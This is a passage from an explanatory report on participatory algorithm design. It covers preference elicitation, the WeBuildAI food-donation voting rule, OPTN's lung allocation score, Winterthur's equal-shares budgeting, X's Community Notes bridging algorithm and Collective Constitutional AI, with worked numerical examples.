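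Another reply is to let people reject the question and rule out AI, which none of the 80 projects allowed. This is partly because of how the projects were selected, since a project that participants had stopped would be unlikely to produce a paper about designing an AI system. But practitioners Delgado's team interviewed also said that discussions often covered how to deploy AI rather than whether to deploy it.

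A "neither" button would be easy to add to a survey, but the kidney would still go to someone, and people who pressed the button would lose their influence over who received it. Their refusal matters only if it reaches somebody who can change the options. In San Francisco, families could not have replaced the school assignment system through anything they entered on the ranking form, but the school board could, and it voted to do so after widespread complaints from families.

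The remaining reply is to have people deliberate before they answer, so that they hear about other people's needs. Information can change a policy. In 2014 Matt Kasman, a doctoral student, showed San Francisco officials simulations of a plan to give local children priority over those from under-served neighbourhoods. In the simulations, the plan slowed progress towards equal access, and the officials rejected it.

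Parents with something to lose may be harder to persuade. Many had struggled to compile their lists but defended them as the best reflection of their child's interests, and advantaged families resisted efforts to widen access. Deliberation also takes time, and the families with the fewest resources have the least to spare.

### Five algorithms for one class

Discussion does not always produce agreement, even when nobody has a stake in the result. In *It would be pretty immoral to choose a random algorithm*, Webb, Patel and colleagues (2019) asked 39 people how a university should assign 34 coursework topics to 34 students. The students had rated every topic from 1 (very unhappy) to 7 (very happy), and participants saw how five algorithms would assign the topics using these real ratings. The averages below are each algorithm's total happiness divided by 34.

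| What the algorithm aims for | Average happiness | Total difference between students |
|---|---|---|
| A1: smallest differences, with at least 70% of the highest possible total happiness | 4.9 | 252 |
| A2: happiest worst-off student, with the same 70% minimum | 5.4 | 1,454 |
| A3: highest total happiness | 6.3 | 994 |
| A4: happiest worst-off student | 5.2 | 1,452 |
| A5: smallest differences | 4.0 | 132 |

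Participants could name more than one favourite. A3 was the most popular, with 27 selections in the first round and 24 in the second, but almost half of all selections went to the other algorithms. People appealed to fairness whichever algorithm they favoured. A supporter of A1 liked that everyone would be at least slightly happy. Another participant called A5 unjust because it left at least one person unhappy, although it treated students most equally.

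Support for A3 could also depend on the stakes. One participant chose it because getting a disliked topic was "not that big of a deal", and another said that a low rating would mean something different if it guaranteed failing the course. Their approval of maximising total happiness for coursework is therefore weak evidence of what they would want when allocating kidneys. Other participants cared about which student deserved a better topic or was suited to it, but none of the five algorithms took either into account.

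About 30% of people's choices of most or least preferred algorithm changed between the first round and the second. Eight people switched to preferring the algorithm they had originally liked least. Between rounds, participants discussed their choices and received a description of how each algorithm worked, so Webb and colleagues could not tell which of the two had changed their minds. Some early choices may have been close to guesses. One participant from a non-technical group said after reading the first questionnaire that it made no sense at all, even though everyone in the study was relatively well educated.

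### Values that keep changing

Practitioners have had the same difficulty when building models to stand in for people. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose papers they had reviewed, seven of them in universities and the rest in industry, a non-profit organisation and the public sector. One academic had worked on a resource-allocation system in which people trained models to decide for them. The academic compared the task to "trying to hit a moving target", because many people had very different priorities by the end of the questions than at the start. A person might begin by wanting resources nearby, then wonder after several comparisons whether poverty and income should count too.

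Delgado and colleagues describe elicited preferences as a snapshot of someone's values and warn that a model built from them can become outdated. If people's values shift while they answer the questions, their early answers are out of date before the model is finished. A designer can reduce that problem by repeating the early questions at the end, but later shifts require a new round of questions. The academic's account concerns changes during questioning, and Boerstler's measurements of reversals covered only two weeks, so neither shows how quickly a model would become outdated over several years.

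Laws and written policies also preserve old judgements, but people know that a ten-year-old law is not a new vote. A personal model keeps casting new votes in someone's name, which can make an old opinion look like current consent. Updating the model takes some of the time it was supposed to save. The same academic had turned to models because people could not vote 100 times a day, with perhaps a minute for each decision. A yearly review would take them far less time, but somebody would have to pay for it.

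A model of a group can become outdated even if nobody changes their mind. Another academic was designing a matching system for an online platform with hundreds of thousands of members, only a few hundred of whom were available at any time. The best way to match them depended on who was available. The academic resorted to simulations that simplified members' preferences to keep the calculations manageable.

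Many of the practitioners wanted to involve people more deeply but lacked the time or money. One admitted that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, but argued that this was better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it replaces more meaningful involvement. Of the 68 projects in their review that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 engaged with them only once, so the designers had no later answers to compare with the first.

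## Field cases where those affected set the weights

Researchers working with a food charity in Pittsburgh met with the same people up to five times over a year, while most teams in Delgado's review did not return to the same people. They built a decision rule that votes on those people's behalf. People affected by a decision have also had some say over the weights in a national rule for lung transplants and over how a Swiss cultural budget was divided.

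### Building a rule with a food charity

The charity, 412 Food Rescue, passes surplus food from shops and caterers to organisations such as food pantries and shelters. When a donor calls, a dispatcher chooses a recipient and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher had over 100 donations to place and often took the convenient option, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would save dispatchers time and spread the food more evenly, but its staff were unsure how much farther volunteers should drive to reach a needier recipient.

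Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, put that question to 23 participants: three staff members, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors. The researchers used the features that people had mentioned most often in earlier interviews about what makes an allocation fair, provided there was reliable data for them. Five of these were travel time, the number of clients a recipient serves, the weeks since its last donation, its total donations over three months, and whether the food was a common type such as bread. The other three were the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood.

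The researchers left out addresses and types of organisation, which might have led participants to guess the clients' race, age or gender. People affected by the rule suggested the features, but the researchers decided which ones to use.

In the first session, each participant answered 40–50 comparisons between two randomly generated recipients. The researchers fitted weights to the answers with the Thurstone-Mosteller model, as Noothigattu's team had done for the Moral Machine. They also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear weights predicted the answers best. Several participants preferred medium-sized organisations to both small and large ones, which a linear rule can't represent. Adding curves captured this preference but slightly reduced accuracy overall, probably because there were too few answers to fit the extra weights.

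In the second session, participants wrote a rule by hand. They gave points to each feature, tried the rule on three to five new comparisons and adjusted it. One volunteer realised that he had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and decided that size should not count. After this session, 13 participants chose to answer another 50–100 comparisons so that their learned models would reflect their revised views.

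### Choosing between two personal models

Fifteen participants completed every stage, and each had two personal models, one learned and one they had written themselves. The researchers drew both as graphs without saying which was which. They went through 50 new comparisons with each participant, looking at every case where the models disagreed with each other or with the participant's own answer. Ten people chose the learned model and five chose the one they had written.

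The learned models matched the new answers more often overall, but the test favoured them. Many participants had retrained their model after writing their rule, so the model reflected more recent thinking. The test also used pairwise comparisons, the same kind of question used to train the models.

One of the five was the director of a shelter and food pantry. His own rule matched 38 of his 50 answers (76%), and the learned model matched 45 (90%). He still chose his own rule, because he believed that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case answers. The learned model was more accurate by the usual measure, which treats his answers as the standard, but he had rejected that standard. He had seen the cases where his rule and his answers differed before choosing, so his choice is hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding.

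A member of staff had the opposite experience. When answering comparisons, she thought about daily operations and prioritised travel time, but when writing a rule she prioritised poverty and income. The written rule appealed to her as an ideal, but she eventually chose the learned model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice. With only one method, the researchers would have recorded only one of these views.

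### Deciding how many votes each group gets

For each donation, every personal model ranks the eligible recipients. The rankings are then combined using a Borda count, which is robust to small prediction errors. The participants also decided whether each group's models should count equally. All but one thought influence should depend on a group's role, and the researchers used the average of the shares the participants proposed.

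| Group | Share of votes | Personal models | Votes per model, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46% | 3 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 24% | 8 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 19% | 6 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 11% | 6 | 1.8 |

Thirteen of the 15 people consulted gave staff the largest share of the votes, on the grounds that staff run the operation and know the whole system. Fourteen, including the donors, put donors last or joint last. These shares can determine the result. Suppose there are only two pantries to choose from, and staff and volunteers prefer the first while recipient organisations and donors prefer the second. The first pantry wins by 65 votes to 35, but it would lose by 9 to 14 if each of the 23 models had one vote.

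Eight of the 23 models belonged to people who had dropped out early because their jobs or schedules changed. The vote still included their models, although these people had never chosen between a learned model and a handwritten one.

Lee and colleagues think participants could hardly benefit from giving false answers, since each model votes on many donations that nobody can foresee. This is a good reason to doubt that lying could win a particular donation. But a large pantry could favour large organisations in every comparison, and its model would then do the same in every vote. The pantry would gain little with three votes in 100, unless several large pantries did this too.

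### What people saw, and how they reacted

The dispatcher's screen showed the 12 highest-ranked recipients. For each one, it highlighted any feature on which the recipient was in the top 10%, such as a high poverty rate, and showed the Borda score as a proportion of the maximum and the average rank from each of the four groups. The dispatcher still made the final choice. Most participants wanted this because a dispatcher might know something that was not in the data. A staff member gave the example of a recipient that loves peaches and bakes pies with them.

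Often none of the 12 recipients was any group's first choice, because a Borda count favours options that everyone ranks fairly high. Seven participants asked to see the groups' first choices as well. The screen showed why a recipient had scored well, but participants would also need the first choices to see what their own group had given up.

Participants also saw the average model for each group. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about driving time. When their models gave it less weight than she expected, she wondered whether she had been hearing mainly from those who complained. Staff also discovered that they disagreed among themselves about whether to favour medium-sized or large organisations. One volunteer came to trust the charity less because its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, the factors that mattered most to her. She still considered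 the algorithm fair because everybody had helped to build it.

All the participants interviewed said that the charity's openness to different groups made them see the algorithm as fairer and trust it more. The study had no comparison group of people who saw the same recommendations without helping to build the algorithm. Those who stayed had volunteered, received $10 an hour and gave their opinions to the team that designed the system. One donor said he considered the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the researchers. That is a sensible reason for him to trust it, but it would not apply to someone who had never met them.

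### A replay of five months of donations

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini index in the table measures inequality, from 0 when every recipient gets the same number of donations to 100 when one recipient gets them all.

| | Dispatchers | Voting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations going to the less-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
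| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread food more evenly and sent more of it to poor areas, without longer drives. Spreading donations evenly does not require a model of anyone's values, since choosing recipients at random gave a Gini index of 32. Also favouring poorer areas and keeping distances short is more impressive. But the researchers did not test a simple rule that they or the staff had written without consulting anyone. A rule that rewarded poverty, short distances and a long wait since the last donation might have done just as well, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from participation.

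The replay also made the algorithm's task easier than a dispatcher's. The researchers excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food, but the remaining recipients in the simulation always answered the phone and never refused food for lack of room, whereas real dispatchers have to find a recipient that will accept the donation.

Food pantry clients had no models of their own and no vote, though an employee of an animal shelter that receives donations had a vote. Staff at recipient organisations spoke for the clients because, Lee and colleagues explain, the charity lacked clients' contact details and clients generally do not know how food reaches a pantry. Almost all the participants were white, and their average household income was $65,700. Lee and colleagues planned to recruit clients for a later version and to test the system in daily use.

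### What the charity uses now

Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* describes a ranking tool that did reach dispatchers, a feature called Suggested Nonprofits in the dispatch software used by 412 Food Rescue and similar charities. The feature grew out of research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the earlier project. It first removes recipients that are closed or can't accept the food, then ranks the others higher if they are close to the donor or have not received food recently. Dispatchers still choose which recipient gets the food. The lead dispatch coordinator at 412 Food Rescue reports that the tool helps experienced staff spread donations and makes it easier to train new staff.

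The tool's published description mentions no personal models, Borda count or shares of the vote. Distance and time since the last donation, which move recipients up the list, are the two features that staff weighted most heavily in the original study. The tool does not use data on food insecurity, because Food Rescue Hero found that local measurements were too patchy for it to treat its partner charities equally. The description mentions neither poverty nor food access, so the effect on the ranking is similar to removing the vote of the volunteer who cared most about them, though missing data may fully explain the omission.

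According to Ridge, in *People Over Algorithms*, recipients in the lowest quarter for donations now get twice as many as before the tool was launched. Ridge works for Food Rescue Hero and gives no figures for similar charities without the tool. Organisations selected for an unusually low count will often receive more in the next period anyway, and the total amount of rescued food may have grown. The doubling is therefore encouraging but does not show how much the ranking contributed.

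### A national score for lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) makes the rules for sharing donated organs in the United States. Its older rules for lungs sorted patients into groups with hard boundaries, so a small difference in distance could put someone in a lower group. In March 2023, OPTN replaced the groups with a system that scores each patient for each available organ and gives the highest priority to the patient with the most points.

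The attributes had to meet federal requirements for organ allocation, and OPTN's lung committee, which includes doctors and transplant recipients, developed the details. In OPTN's *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), a presentation for a public consultation, the committee said it had based the proposal on community feedback from earlier that year. As part of that feedback, members of the public and transplant professionals compared the score's goals two at a time. Researchers separately fitted weights to rankings from the old system, which showed the priorities implicit in its rules. The committee proposed the final weights and OPTN's board approved them in December 2021, so the public's comparisons were advisory.

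OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) lists both the original weights and those that replaced them in May 2026:

| What earns points | Maximum from 2023 | Maximum from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type, antibodies or height that rule out many donors | 15 | 14.17 |
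| Being under 18, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.61 |
| Being close to the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

This is an additive model with curves, because the points do not always rise in a straight line. Under the 2023 rule, the points for urgency are

25 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

where d is the number of days in the next year that the patient can expect to live without a transplant. Someone expected to live no days gets all 25 points, and someone expected to live the whole year gets none. Half a year earns only 4.17 points, because 25^0.5 is 5 and 25 × (5 − 1)/24 = 4.17. The curve therefore saves most of its points for patients who are very close to death. Points for survival after the transplant do rise in a straight line, so four years out of five earn 20 of the 25.

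### Two patients under two sets of weights

Suppose two adults need the same lungs. Without a transplant, Patient J can expect to live for half of the next year, and Patient K for 80% of it. J is at a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor, and K is 100 nautical miles away. Both have blood type O and would live for four of the next five years after a transplant. For each of them, antibodies rule out half of all donors, and height also rules out half.

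| | J, 2023 rule | K, 2023 rule | J, 2026 rule | K, 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 4.17 | 0.94 | 3.94 | 0.89 |
| Survival after transplant | 20.00 | 20.00 | 18.89 | 18.89 |
| Blood type | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.72 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies and height | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Under 18 or past donor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Distance | 7.18 | 8.84 | 3.75 | 13.20 |
| Total | **37.26** | **35.69** | **32.16** | **38.56** |

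J comes first under the 2023 rule, but K comes first under the 2026 rule. The published weight for distance rose by half, from 10 to 15, while K's advantage from being closer grew almost sixfold, from 1.66 points to 9.45. The advantage grew more than the weight because OPTN also replaced the curve that converts distance into points. The new curve is nearly flat from 100 to 400 nautical miles, then falls steeply between 400 and 1,000. If J's hospital had been 400 miles away, K's advantage from distance would have been about 0.4 points under both rules.

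Anyone who read only the table of weights would therefore misjudge the change. The curves are also public, and a determined reader can check them with a calculator, as we did. The survival estimates are harder to follow because separate statistical models produce them from a long list of medical facts, including age, oxygen needs and how far the patient can walk in six minutes.

### What happened after 2023

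OPTN made the first correction within seven months, in September 2023, when it changed how the score treated blood type to try to improve access for patients with type O. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early evidence, reports that transplant rates rose under the new system and fewer patients died while waiting. It also reports that patients with type O remained at a disadvantage, that lungs travelled further and that more organs went to patients out of sequence, that is, in a different order from the official list.

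Lungs deteriorate while staff contact one hospital after another. In November 2025, the chair of the lung committee told OPTN's board that the number of hospitals on each list of matched patients had risen by 50% since the score came into force (OPTN, 2025). The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, had documented a rise in out-of-sequence allocation that coincided with the new score. A score that looks fair on paper can still fail if the people using it find it too slow and bypass it.

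The committee studied giving more weight to short distances. The chair warned the board that this could make placement easier but might increase deaths on the waiting list. The committee "voted unanimously not to change" the points, according to its record as quoted by the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group. According to the foundation, both the professionals and the transplant recipients on the committee feared that more of the most urgent patients would die.

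On 20 November 2025 the board made the change anyway, using its emergency powers, and the new weights took effect on 7 May 2026. The public could comment only after the board had decided. OPTN set the change to lapse after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The lung case shows that people can understand a rule without having the power to change it. Committee members had helped to write the score and could say exactly what the new weights would do, but the board could overrule all of them.

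Publishing the weights let people argue about specific numbers. Among the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, one person asked the board to keep urgency at 25 points and give past organ donors more than 4.7. Another objected that the board had taken five points from the category for biological disadvantages, but the tables show that this category lost only 0.83 points and the other categories lost the rest. Readers can misunderstand a published rule, but other people can check their claims against the tables.

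Neither the 2023 score nor the 2026 change has a comparison group, because each applied to the whole country at once. More transplants and fewer deaths could partly reflect a larger supply of organs or better care. The cause of the rise in out-of-sequence allocation is also unclear. The lung score is unlikely to be the only cause, because the kidney committee was also discussing work on the problem in July 2025, when no composite score had replaced the rules for kidneys.

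OPTN's plan for monitoring the 2026 change treats August 2025 to early May 2026 as a separate period, when awareness of out-of-sequence allocation had increased but the weights had not yet changed. If hospitals had already started following the list more closely during those months, analysts could avoid crediting that improvement to the new weights.

### The kidney plan on hold

OPTN intended to introduce the same type of score for kidneys. Its committees published a concept paper in 2021 and asked for feedback in 2022, according to OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Update*. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2023) reports that by October 2023 the kidney committee had designed curves for the attributes and was adjusting the plan with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They used simulations to examine transplant rates for children, access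 for patients whose antibodies rule out many donors, and travel distances.

The committee has not finished that work. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2025) records that in July 2025 the chair said the plan had been "shelved for now" and acknowledged members' frustration after their long effort. OPTN's November 2025 summary lists the project as paused since July. Kidney patients therefore have no composite score of this kind, and the simulations cannot show whether hospitals would have followed one more faithfully than they followed the lung score.

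### Using lay people's weights only to break ties

In an earlier experiment, Freedman and colleagues gave public preferences a much smaller role. Their paper, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, concerns kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donor has an incompatible kidney. Two patient-donor pairs can swap if each donor matches the other pair's patient. With many pairs, an algorithm searches for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants.

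Several sets of kidney swaps may produce the same number of transplants. Suppose pair 1 can swap with either pair 2 or pair 3, but not both. Two patients get kidneys in either case, and the ordinary algorithm may choose arbitrarily. Freedman's version chooses between the patients in pairs 2 and 3 using pooled scores from a survey of lay people. If choosing pair 3 allowed a three-way swap with another pair, the algorithm would choose that swap because it adds a transplant, however low the public's score for those patients.

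This limit protects patients from some of the harm a badly fitted weight could do, since the weights can never reduce the number of transplants. It also prevents the public from expressing the view that one urgent case matters more than two mild ones. The researchers chose the survey's features after asking lay people what should count. They could compare the altered algorithm with the ordinary one on the same simulated patients, which was impossible for lungs. But they tested it only in simulation, so no patient lost a kidney to the tie-break, and no hospital or patient group had to decide whether to keep it.

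### Dividing real money in Winterthur

A cultural foundation in the Swiss city of Winterthur draws about 40 residents by lot each year to distribute roughly 400,000 Swiss francs (CHF) to local projects. *Komitee Equal Shares* (Yang and Scheurer, 2025) describes how the 2025 committee used a new algorithm to do this. The committee's 38 residents considered 121 proposals and awarded CHF 378,901 to 43 of them.

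The algorithm builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which cities in Poland and Switzerland have used for public budgets. More common methods fund the project with the most votes, then the next, until the money runs out. Suppose 10 residents share a budget of CHF 10,000. Six want three concerts that cost CHF 3,000 each, and the other four want a workshop that costs CHF 4,000. Under the more common methods, the three concerts get CHF 9,000 because each has six votes, and the workshop gets nothing.

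The Method of Equal Shares instead gives each resident an equal share of the budget, here CHF 1,000 of virtual money, which only they can spend. A project wins funding if its supporters can pay for it together. The price q of one point of support must satisfy

cost = sum over residents of the smaller of (q × the resident's points for the project) and (the resident's remaining money)

The algorithm funds the project with the lowest q, deducts the payments and repeats. If every supporter gives a project one point, a concert costs each of its six supporters CHF 500, so q is 500. After two concerts they have nothing left for a third. The workshop costs each of its four supporters CHF 1,000, which they can just afford. The six residents have therefore decided how 60% of the money is spent, and the other four have decided how the remaining 40% is spent.

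When people give a project different numbers of points, each pays in proportion to their points until their money runs out. If Ruth gives a CHF 90 project two points and Omar gives it one, the price per point, q, is CHF 30, so Ruth pays CHF 60 and Omar pays CHF 30.

### Balancing votes against shared criteria

The Winterthur committee also wanted to judge what projects would do for the city. Its members agreed on eight "impact fields" describing the effects they wanted their funding to have, and weighted the fields online. They then assessed the proposals in small groups, each focusing on one field, before voting individually. In the new version of the algorithm, both the residents and the fields have virtual money.

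How the budget is split between residents and impact fields can decide which projects win. Suppose a project in the 10-person example costs CHF 3,000 and has only two supporters. If residents hold the whole budget, the two supporters have CHF 2,000 and cannot pay for it. If half of the budget instead goes to two impact fields, with CHF 2,500 each, the two supporters have only CHF 1,000, but if the project is rated highly in one field, that field's money can cover the remaining CHF 2,000. A concert at the same price with four supporters and no money from the fields would lose from this change, because its supporters would have CHF 2,000 instead of CHF 4,000 and could no longer pay for it.

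This split works like a weight on personal preference relative to shared criteria. Yang and Scheurer involved the residents in designing the algorithm and studied which split the residents considered fair. The residents thus influenced the features, their weights and how the two kinds of judgement were combined. In Pittsburgh, the participants set the weights and the voting shares, while the researchers chose the Borda count.

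For each winning project, the algorithm produces a receipt showing how much of the cost came from individuals and how much from the impact fields. A resident can check that the payments add up to the cost. As with Proportional Sequential Borda, people can follow a decision afterwards but cannot predict it from one project's merits alone. An applicant whose project lost would also need to know what extra support would have made it affordable.

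The committee could inspect the results on the day of the decision. Because the foundation redraws the committee each year, a resident who wanted a different split next time would have to persuade the foundation or a committee that might not include them. Someone can rerun the 2025 votes under another budget rule to see which projects would have gained or lost. But no comparison group of residents used ordinary voting that year, so we cannot tell from the Winterthur results whether equal shares helped people understand the outcome better or just gave them more to discuss.

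## Systems that look for agreement between opposing groups

The Method of Equal Shares lets four residents out of ten control 40% of a budget, but some decisions can't be divided like this. A fact-check either appears under a post or it doesn't, and a company that trains one chatbot for everybody needs one set of principles. For these cases, designers have built "bridging" rules, which select options that people who usually disagree can both accept. Bridging gives each side something closer to a veto than to a proportional share of the decisions.

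### How X chooses its fact-checks

Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X, began in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteer contributors write notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other contributors rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful (*From Birdwatch to Community Notes*, 2026). Until February 2022, a note qualified if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, 2026). That rule favoured whichever political side had more raters, because contributors tended to approve notes by people who shared their views.

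The algorithm that replaced it counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. It models each rating as

overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The rater term is high for people who call most notes helpful. Viewpoints are positive or negative numbers that the software infers from patterns in the ratings, without anyone labelling contributors as left-wing or right-wing. The product of the rater's and note's viewpoints raises the predicted rating if they have the same sign and lowers it otherwise. The note term is the approval that generous raters and shared viewpoints don't explain.

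The software searches for the numbers that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. According to *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026), X shows a note if its term is at least 0.40 and may classify it as not helpful if the term is below −0.05. Notes with terms between these values stay hidden.

Suppose 28 people, 24 with a viewpoint of +1 and four with a viewpoint of −1, rate two notes. The overall mean is 0.3, all the rater terms are zero, and we ignore the penalty.

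| | "Helpful" from the 24 | "Helpful" from the four | Share "helpful" | Note's viewpoint | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note M | 24 | 0 | 86% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Note N | 18 | 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.45 |

The new rule shows N and hides M, the reverse of what the old rule would have done. For M, the formula gives 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1 for the larger group and 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0 for the smaller, which matches their ratings. Three-quarters of each group liked N, so N's viewpoint is zero and its term is 0.75 − 0.3 = 0.45.

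If the two groups have viewpoints of +1 and −1, the note term is the average of their approval rates minus the overall mean, so the group of four counts as much as the group of 24. Even if all 24 approve of a note, it still needs approval from at least two of the four.

X's *Update ranking-notes.md* (2025), a change to the official documentation, describes a working system that runs several versions of the model on different slices of the ratings, including separate versions for particular topics. It also adds a rule that a note counts as not helpful if its average rating is 0.4 or less on each side of the viewpoint scale, with at least three raters per side, and the average of the two sides is 0.3 or less.

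X publishes the code, documentation and ratings, so a programmer can rerun the calculation. On its help page, X explains to everyone else that a note appears once enough people with different points of view find it helpful. Most users can follow that idea, but they can't check a particular decision by hand, because a note's score depends on its raters' viewpoints, which the algorithm estimates from how they rated other notes. One contributor complained in a proposed note, preserved in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), that "you need to be an actual mathematician to understand" the algorithm.

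### Where the neutral point lies

The example treated zero as the neutral viewpoint, but the ratings do not determine where zero belongs. If the neutral point were 0.6 on the old scale, the larger group would be at 0.4 and the smaller at −1.6. Raising M's term from 0.20 to 0.50 would then keep its predicted ratings at 1 and 0 (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.3 + 0.5 − 1.6 × 0.5). N's term would stay at 0.45 because its viewpoint is zero, so M would rank above N even though no rating had changed.

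Gamba, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?*, prove that such a reversal is possible for any two notes with different viewpoints. If notes have an objective quality, no method that uses only the ratings can always rank them correctly. In practice, the penalty on large values determines which order the system produces. Under the paper's assumptions, this penalty moves the neutral point from its true position part of the way towards the average reviewer.

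In simulations with equal penalties and moderately lopsided pools of reviewers, the neutral point moved about halfway towards the pool's average viewpoint. The average for the 28 raters is 0.71, so a shift of half that size would raise M's term to 0.38, just short of the threshold. A political side can therefore gain some influence by signing up more reviewers, even though the formula is meant to stop a side from winning because it has more of them.

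Gamba and colleagues tested this on simulated ratings and left out X's extra filters, so the size of the effect on the real site is unknown. They suggest adding outside information, such as expert judgements of some notes or whether a note cites sources. Experts have viewpoints too, so using their judgements still involves choosing a neutral point, though it makes that choice explicit. Requiring high approval on both sides would also help, because the notes that passed would have viewpoints near zero, and moving the neutral point barely changes the terms of such notes.

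A single viewpoint scale can also miss a disagreement that cuts across the main political divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits two scales to X's data from June 2026. A note could win support from both ends of the first scale and still divide people along the second.

### Less polarised, or more cautious?

Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the algorithm change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors. The viewpoints the model inferred became less sharply split into two camps. Negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39% of the total, but they were less closely tied to the division between camps. These patterns also held among contributors active in both periods.

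The evidence that the notes themselves improved is weaker. Ten evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). The new algorithm also decided the status of fewer notes. It applied to everyone at once, so there was no comparison group, and Bertani and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's growth may have contributed to the changes.

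Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret a similar trend less favourably. From September 2022, X made new contributors earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the algorithm's eventual verdicts. The share of raters on the minority side then fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between how they rated notes and how closely the notes matched their own viewpoints fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The researchers conclude that minority contributors had started to anticipate the majority's view.

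The same fall would occur if people had begun to judge notes on their merits, as the designers wanted. The ratings don't show whether contributors became fairer or more cautious. Alimohammadi and colleagues also found that controversial posts received fewer notes than other posts after the change. This fits caution better, although interest in those topics may have changed for other reasons. Asking contributors to rate some notes privately, with no effect on their standing, would be a more direct test.

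### Notes that arrive late or disappear

Reaching agreement takes time. Bertani and colleagues cite research finding that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, and that notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts typically occur within about six hours. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox* found a median delay of more than 15 hours.

Alimohammadi and colleagues cite earlier work that found posts received about 50% fewer reposts when a note appeared within 12 hours, but less than 10% fewer when it took about 48 hours. X announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, and *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025) attributes the pilot to public criticism that notes were too slow.

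Giving more influence to raters whose past ratings were informative can also speed up decisions. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) multiplies the note term by a number for each rater. This number is high if the person's ratings, after accounting for viewpoint, tend to follow the notes' estimated quality. On 365,000 notes from before the 2024 US presidential election, the method matched the standard model's accuracy with 26–40% fewer ratings on widely rated notes. Accuracy here means consistency with other ratings, since nobody has a list of the correct verdicts. The extra number would make individual decisions harder to follow.

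Goyal and colleagues also point out a weakness in the standard model. The penalty keeps new raters near zero until they have rated enough notes, so a newly recruited partisan looks neutral. Organised groups can also act after a note has appeared, because new ratings keep changing the note's term. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) observe that even an accurate note can stop being shown.

Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note that refuted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note as unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost its status. The timing suggests that the campaign worked, but other raters could have caused the change.

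These problems now matter beyond X. Meta has introduced its own version of X's system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, according to Meta's *Community Notes*, and ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Its Oversight Board has drawn up factors to consider before using the system in other countries, including how repressive a country is, since the notes depend on people being willing to take part.

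### From votes to principles for a chatbot

Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, has a language model judge answers against a written list of principles called a constitution. Developers normally write the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked about 1,000 Americans what the principles should be. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

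Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. Each statement then received a score for agreement across the groups:

score = [(agree votes in group 1 + 1) / (votes in group 1 + 2)] × [(agree votes in group 2 + 1) / (votes in group 2 + 2)]

The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme score. Multiplying means that strong support in one group cannot make up for rejection by the other, as two invented statements show:

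| | Agree in larger group (898 votes) | Agree in smaller group (98 votes) | Agree overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement R | 854 | 9 | 87% | 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 |
| Statement S | 629 | 69 | 70% | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

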